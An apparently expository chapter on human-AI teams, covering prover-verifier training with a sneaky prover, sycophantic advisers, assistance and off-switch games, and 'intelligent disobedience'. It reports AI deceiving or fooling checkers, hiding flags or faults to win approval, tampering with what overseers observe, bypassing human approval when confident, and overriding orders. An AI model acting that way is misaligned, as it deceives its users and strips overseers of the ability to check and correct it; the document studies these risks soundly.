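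Training on the outcome had therefore made the model better at maths but harder for a person to oversee. The researchers' remedy is a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller one that judges them, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays either a helpful role, earning reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, earning reward for incorrect solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so it learns to resist the tricks that worked before.

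Unlike the verifier, the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no chance to learn from persuasive mistakes. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, while the helpful prover became more accurate and its solutions stayed coherent. Human checkers also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, although training had used only the small model as a verifier. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and far more of them were correct.

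The model trained to be checkable was still less accurate than the model trained on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm uncaught errors do. Suppose a model trained for accuracy is wrong 5% of the time and a checker catches a fifth of its errors, while a model trained to be checkable is wrong 12% of the time and the checker catches four-fifths. In a hundred answers, the accurate model leaves 4 errors uncaught and 1 to fix, and the checkable model leaves 2.4 uncaught and 9.6 to fix. The checkable model is better if an uncaught error is more than about 5.4 times as bad as having to fix a caught one, which is plausible for a drug dose and unlikely for a restaurant menu.

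The researchers suggest that a model might avoid the tax by reasoning separately and then writing a proof for the checker. That would help a person who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but she wouldn't learn how the model reached it. In 2026, OpenAI also discussed how far people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which it calls monitorability.

One limit of this method for training teammates is that it needs problems with known answers, which much shared work lacks. The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as those errors grew subtler, though Kirchner and colleagues say this result comes from a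 pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the training produces a model that can write solutions that are very easy to check and, when instructed differently, very misleading ones.

### Agreeing where the person feels sure

A designer can make a partner match a person's expectations more directly by training it to agree with her. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, study what this does to a team in which the AI advises and the person decides. In their model, she follows her own judgement on cases where she feels confident. On the others she follows the AI with probability r, where

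r = 1 − (how often the AI disagrees with her on the cases where she feels confident).

They base this on research suggesting that people lose trust mainly when an AI contradicts them on something they feel sure about. Suppose she is right on 80% of the cases she feels confident about, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on all of them. The AI disagrees with her on the other 20%, so under the formula she takes its advice only 80% of the time on the cases where she needs help, whereas an AI that copied her mistakes would keep all her trust.

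Amin and colleagues call this the complementarity-alignment tradeoff. An AI earns trust by agreeing with the person where she is sure, and improves the result by being right where she isn't. They prove that, under their assumptions, a single model generally can't do both as well as possible. They propose training one model to agree and another on the cases people find hard, then showing the person advice from whichever is more confident. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. Without AI advice, simulated people based on judgements collected from real ones were right 65.1% of the time.

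| AI adviser | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to agree with the person | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained on cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, choosing the more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The agreeable adviser made the team worse than the person alone, as one would expect from an AI trained purely for approval, because its simulated users trusted it and then followed its advice on the dog breeds. The pair of models produced the best team, which Amin and colleagues take as evidence for adaptive partners. But the pair was right 82.6% of the time by itself, so adding people lowered accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. The team therefore fails Li and Nakahara's standard, which requires a team to beat each of its members.

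The model's assumptions are also somewhat doubtful. In the model, the person always follows her own judgement when she feels confident, so the AI can't do harm by agreeing or good by disagreeing. But a real colleague is often most useful when telling someone who feels sure that they are wrong. An AI that has learned to agree whenever the person feels sure will also agree when she has missed a tumour or a bug. She can predict its answer perfectly in those cases, but she learns nothing from it. Knowing where the AI fails is much more useful to her than trust that depends on its agreement, so a designer who has a choice should try to give her that knowledge first.

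*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes to do so by telling users how well the AI performs on particular groups of cases. If someone had told the woman on her first day that B was bad at handwritten claims, she could have skipped the expensive learning period. The developer has to find those weak spots by testing, and the description has to change when the AI does.

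### When predictability misleads

Predictability is only useful if the partner is also good enough at the rest of the work. Suppose partner C is always right on half of the claims and always wrong on the other half, and the woman can tell the halves apart. She takes over the half it gets wrong, and the team is right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time. That is the same as with the unpredictable partner A, but she does half of the work. If taking over requires any time or effort, C is the worse choice. In the extreme case, the model that Bansal and colleagues trained on one set of credit data learned to be uncertain about everything. It was completely predictable, but it left the person to do the whole job.

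A predictable partner can also lead people to stop checking its work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) refers to research on how the degree of automation affects complacency, and partner B shows how a good record might cause it. After a thousand correct decisions on ordinary claims, the woman has good reason to accept the next one unread. If a new type of policy then lowers B's accuracy on those claims from 100% to 90%, the team's accuracy drops from 95% to 87.5%, and nothing in her routine reveals the drop.

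Spot checks offer protection for little effort. If she compares 20 ordinary claims a month with the eventual correct decision, the chance of finding at least one error after such a drop is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With five checks it is 41%. The checks look like a waste of time in months when nothing has changed, so a partner that asked for them would gain neither her approval nor a better short-term score.

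People may also feel that they can predict a partner when they can't. McDonald and Gonzalez's players rated a cook as more predictable when they could see its settings, but a rating like this doesn't show whether they could say what it would do next. The worker who distrusted Marvin only on small red circles presumably felt well informed too. In the insurance example, suppose the woman recognises 80% of the hard claims and mistakes 20% of the easy ones for hard ones. Taking over an easy claim lowers its accuracy from 100% to 80%, so the team's accuracy is

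0.85 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.90.

B has now lost its whole advantage over A, even before counting her extra time. Designers should therefore test predictability instead of asking people about it. They can show people cases, have them predict whether the AI will get each one right, and score the predictions. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a large study, found that people who won more often estimated the AI's abilities more accurately. Better estimates may have helped them win, or skilled players may have been better at both. There is still little evidence on which kinds of mistake people can learn to foresee. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

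Legible displays are also risky because an AI can learn to show people what they want to see. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot that can work out which movement best reveals its goal can use the same ability to suggest a false one. A coding agent's list of changes or an adviser's stated confidence can mislead in the same way if training rewards whatever reassures people.

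Suppose partner B flags the claims it predicts it will get wrong, which the woman can't recognise otherwise. The flags interrupt her, and she gives B lower ratings on days with many of them. If training on those ratings halves the number of flags, she takes over only half of the hard claims and the team's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. If the flags disappear, accuracy falls to 85%. Meanwhile, B seems more confident and its ratings go up.

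The same thing can happen to the surprises that reveal faults. Suppose training teaches a partner to make its reports look normal, so that only 20% of its faults surprise the person monitoring it, instead of 80%. If its sound behaviour still surprises her 2% of the time, she now catches 20 of the 100 faults in 10,000 cases, down from 80, and only 9% of her surprises come from faults. Because she is surprised less often overall, the partner will seem more predictable to her.

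A designer can avoid some of this by training B's flags on their accuracy instead of the woman's reactions to them. B should gain reward when it flags a claim it got wrong and lose reward when it flags a correct one. The woman's ratings can still determine how the flags look and whether they arrive one at a time or in a batch before lunch.

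## When a partner should act against an instruction

People can learn to catch an AI partner's mistakes, but they also make mistakes, including in the instructions they give. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to delete a folder of old backups, and the agent has found that the folder holds the only copy of last month's customer records. An agent trained on the developer's immediate approval has a reason to delete the folder, because she will see a finished job. An agent trained on a score that penalizes lost records will keep it. But that agent will also ignore her whenever doing so raises the score, even if the score omits something she cares about.

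A third position is that the partner should serve what the person wants, which it has to infer from her behaviour. It should treat her orders, ratings and corrections, as well as the score, as evidence of her goal, and shouldn't maximise any of them for its own sake.

An assistance game is a mathematical version of this position. The person and the AI share the expected team reward J(π, h) from earlier, but the reward at each step also depends on θ, which describes the person's goal. The person knows θ and the AI doesn't, so the AI has to work out what earns reward while it helps. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2014 and 2016.

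Suppose the agent has written a new feature and estimates a 50% chance that it does what the developer wants. The developer checks little, so she gives a thumbs-up 80% of the time if the feature is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. A thumbs-up raises the estimate only to 57%. If the feature would pass its tests 95% of the time when right and 20% of the time when wrong, a pass alone raises the estimate to 83%, and both signals together raise it to 86%. If the agent has hidden the error messages, she will approve whether or not the feature is right, so her thumbs-up is no evidence.

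In an assistance game, the AI's reward depends on the person's real goal and not on her feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, but that claim is too strong when the AI and the person see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that an AI in an assistance game can still gain by tampering with what the person observes.

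### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who gives a robot an order at each step. The robot infers her goal from the orders so far and then decides what to do. She is "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders the better option but sometimes slips:

P(she orders option a) ∝ exp(value of a / β).

If β is close to zero she always orders the best option, and if it is very large she orders at random. The paper defines two quantities:

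obedience = P(the robot does what she ordered)

autonomy advantage = E[reward for what the robot did − reward for what she ordered].

When the robot follows an order, the two rewards in the second formula are equal, so their difference is zero. Any advantage must therefore come from orders the robot doesn't follow.

Suppose a workshop owner orders parts through an AI purchasing agent. Every part comes in a cheap and a durable version, and she consistently prefers one version. The version she prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. With β = 1, she orders the version she prefers 73% of the time.

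Each order for a durable part multiplies the odds that she prefers durable parts by about 2.7. If the agent starts out undecided and she orders four durable parts and then a cheap one, the odds that she prefers durable parts are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore buys a durable part the fifth time too. Always obeying earns an average reward of 0.73 per order. An agent that has learned her preference earns 1, an advantage of 0.27, and it obeys 73% of her orders because it follows only those that match what she wants.

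Milli and colleagues prove that an optimal robot with the right model never does worse on average than one that always obeys. They also prove that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never slips, she always orders the best option and the robot has nothing to correct. If she slips often, the robot has more to gain from disobeying but learns her preference more slowly. With β = 2, the owner orders the right kind only 62% of the time, so the eventual advantage is 0.38, but after the same five orders the agent is only 82% sure of her preference.

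### When the robot's model is incomplete

These results assume that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. Suppose the purchasing agent's model includes price and durability but not whether a part fits the machine. The owner prefers durable parts, but for a share m of her orders only the cheap version fits. The agent buys the durable one anyway, and its advantage becomes

0.27 × (1 − m) − 0.73 × m = 0.27 − m.

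If fit decides more than 27% of the orders, she would be better off with an agent that obeyed her. The limit is lower when mistakes lose more points. If a part that doesn't fit loses 3 points, she will rarely order the wrong one, because a noisily rational person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The agent still overrides her whenever only the cheap part fits, so it does worse than an obedient one once fit decides more than about 6% of the orders.

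Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient robots. When the models instead included irrelevant features, the robots obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend making the robot's model too rich rather than too simple.

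*Should Robots Be Obedient?* proposes a way for a robot to check whether its model of its owner's goals is missing something. The robot obeys for a fixed period, ten orders in the simulations, and tests whether each order, taken alone, makes sense under some goal that its model can represent. If the owner buys a part that is both more expensive and less durable than another, no sensible weighting of price and durability explains the choice, so she probably cares about something else. If many orders fail this test, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the check improved performance when the robot's model lacked features and made no difference otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

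The agent could also ask the owner about every order that conflicts with its model. Suppose each question subtracts 0.1 from the gain on that order, and the owner always gives the right answer once she has looked again. The table shows the average gain per order compared with always obeying.

| Share of orders decided by fit (m) | Override | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| 10% | +0.17 | +0.21 |
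| 30% | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| 50% | −0.23 | +0.08 |

Asking does slightly worse than not asking when the model is perfect and much better when it isn't. Designers rarely know whether the model is perfect, so asking seems the better default unless questions are burdensome or there is no time for them.

### Why a confident partner stops asking

An AI partner also needs a reason to wait for the answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to her and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is uncertain about U. Its incentive to wait is

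E[ q(U) × U ] − max(E[U], 0),

where q(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of leaving the decision to her, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without her.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
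|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot can't do worse by waiting for the decision of a person who never makes mistakes, because she blocks only bad actions. Waiting helps as long as the robot has any doubt, but it helps less as the robot becomes more confident. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the robot does better, by its own estimate, if it bypasses her once its confidence exceeds 95%.

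A partner should sometimes act against an instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big off switch.

But the robot's decision depends on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. If it is 99% confident about actions that are good only 70% of the time, it acts alone and earns 4 on average, when it could have earned 6.5 by waiting. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. A robot that is right 99% of the time but always waits for this person earns 9.4 instead of 9.8, even before counting her time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a robot that is too uncertain as too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and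 colleagues advise designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately, which is hard for goals that nobody has written down.

The game also assumes the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is in the old or the new format. All four combinations of version and format are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

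| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the person's approval, her best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average payoff is 1.75. Under the best policy, the AI therefore acts without a perfectly rational person's approval half the time.

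If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could average 2 by running the code only when it worked, and the AI would never have to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can leave every decision to a rational person if it can pass on everything it has observed. In some of their examples, partial communication instead leads the AI to defer less. Giving the person more information can have the same effect.

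### An assistant that works out what to build

Most earlier assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. Each correct change to the building earns the pair a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

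A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to try out possible moves.

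The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of them. The best simulated person combined imitation of these recordings with some planning. Simulated people who only maximised the score produced the worst assistants. They built at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people built 42%.

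Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants based on human data. They trained the first to predict a builder's next move, much as autocomplete predicts text, and made the second by fine-tuning a copy of the first to imitate the experienced player. The table shows how each assistant performed with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
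|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the experienced player | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Then 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they removed one or two wrong ones.

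The study is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what a person does. It is weaker evidence against training on approval, because the researchers didn't test an assistant trained on ratings. They thought single moves, such as a step to the left, were too hard to judge. The better-liked assistant also saved more work, so the study doesn't show what happens when the assistant people prefer isn't the one that helps more. Nobody gave the assistant an order it might have had reason to refuse.

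The method also needs the true goal during training. In Minecraft, the blueprint provides that goal. For a coding assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated developer, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the developer hadn't noticed. But test results are also a measured score, and an assistant can exploit gaps in the tests.

### Refusing an order

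The standard example of justified refusal is a guide dog that won't step into the road when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates need this ability and describes it in five steps. The agent keeps a standing aim, such as the handler's safety. It works out the purpose of the current command, infers how the handler plans to achieve it, and checks whether the plan conflicts with that purpose or the standing aim. If it does, the agent can propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

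The conflict may lie several steps ahead. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler can't manage. The robot can suggest another route straight away, and the handler still gets where they were going.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a handler and a dog as two players. The handler proposes an action, and the dog either carries it out or stays put. The handler can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the dog can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The dog earns a point for refusing a harmful action, loses one for refusing any other, and gets no reward for reaching the goal. If a safe route exists, the two still reach the goal when both play optimally.

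The model also contains "safety traps", situations in which no safe action leads to the goal. The handler keeps proposing actions, the dog keeps blocking the harmful ones, and it earns a point each time. The dog's reward therefore favours entering a trap over reaching the goal, although a handler who insists on actions that lead to the goal can prevent this. A designer who counts prevented accidents as the joint outcome could get a partner that is very safe but useless. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the surroundings don't change and that the dog always knows which actions are harmful, but real partners make mistakes about both.

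People seem to accept refusals when the danger is obvious. For *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people to read ten short scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate loaded beyond the robot's capacity. In each scenario the robot complied, refused while expressing concern for people, or refused and offered a safer alternative.

| Robot's response | Average trust (7-point scale) |
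|---|---|
| Complies | 2.84 |
| Refuses with concern | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers an alternative | 6.20 |

This suggests that obedience doesn't always earn more approval. However, every request was clearly risky, and the participants were reading about somebody else's order. They might have been less forgiving if a robot had refused an order that they had given themselves and thought was safe.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulated benchmark in which agents decide whether to comply, refuse, ask a question or propose something else. With the kinds of simulated user they had trained on, four learned agents refused 14 to 17 times per episode and caused harm on fewer than 2% of risky orders. With unfamiliar users and noisier information about risk, the agents' models fitted less well. The agents refused more often, 25 to 32 times per episode, but still caused harm on 8% to 11% of risky orders.

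Removing the agent's options to ask or to propose an alternative did more damage in the familiar setting than any other change tested. Harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the agent became much worse at telling which orders to refuse. The benchmark simulates users' trust with formulas partly fitted to ratings from 54 people, so it can't show how real users would react.

### Goals that change

Milli and colleagues treat the person's goal as fixed. Suppose the workshop owner has ordered 20 durable parts in a row, then her budget is cut and she wants cheap ones from then on. An agent that treats all her orders as evidence of one permanent preference will override her next 19 orders, because each new order only cancels out one old one.

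The agent does better if it assumes a 5% chance before each order that her preference has switched. It then overrides the first two cheap orders and follows the third. But it never becomes more than about 97% sure of her preference, so it will sometimes follow an order she gave by mistake. It might also keep overriding her for a while after a sudden change, which is when she most needs it to listen. Asking her after the first cheap order would settle whether her preference had changed.

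People also work out what they want as they go. A developer may ask for a feature, try it and realise that she wanted something simpler. The agent then had no settled θ to infer at the start, and if it insisted on her original goal, it would be holding her to a plan she had dropped. But an agent rewarded for meeting her current goal can gain by steering her towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

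Even a stable goal can be hard to infer. One of Mirsky's examples of useful disobedience is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismisses the correction, to protect the document. But a lawyer may dismiss a correction because she is quoting a contract that contains the error. Her dismissal is strong evidence that she saw the suggestion and doesn't want it, and the checker's model probably doesn't include her reason.

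### What overriding does to oversight

A partner that sometimes overrides instructions is harder to oversee, even if it is usually right, because its sensible departures make its faulty ones harder to notice. The person has to judge each departure separately, since reversing them all would undo the partner's good decisions and accepting them all would let its mistakes through. The partner's explanations may help, but a faulty partner can also give a convincing explanation.

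Mirsky acknowledges several of these problems. An override that goes against the person's intuition can reduce trust even when it turns out well, and it may be unclear who is responsible when it turns out badly. People could also exploit an agent's ability to disobey to get it to ignore its safeguards. Mirsky would begin with settings where the person and the AI fully share a goal, define clearly where the AI may act alone, and leave ultimate control with its human designers.

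Designers can set a much lower bar for declining to act than for doing something else instead, because declining is usually easier to notice and reverse. A guide dog that stands still leaves the handler free to find out what is wrong and choose another way. Mirsky also imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If the robot is wrong about the fire, repeating the order won't undo the mistake. Declining isn't always safe, though, since a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going.

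Orders to stop deserve separate treatment because they are how a person corrects the agent's other behavior. An agent that weighs a stop order against its own confidence will ignore the order when it is most sure of itself, including when it is wrong. For most work, it seems better for the agent to stop first and argue afterwards. The designer can specify the exceptions, such as the toddler in the car, in advance.

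People can also agree to refusals in advance. Someone who chooses a guide dog accepts that it will sometimes disobey. Similarly, the workshop owner could tell her purchasing agent to query any part that doesn't fit, even if she has ordered it. She may be annoyed when the agent queries an order, but it is doing what she asked.
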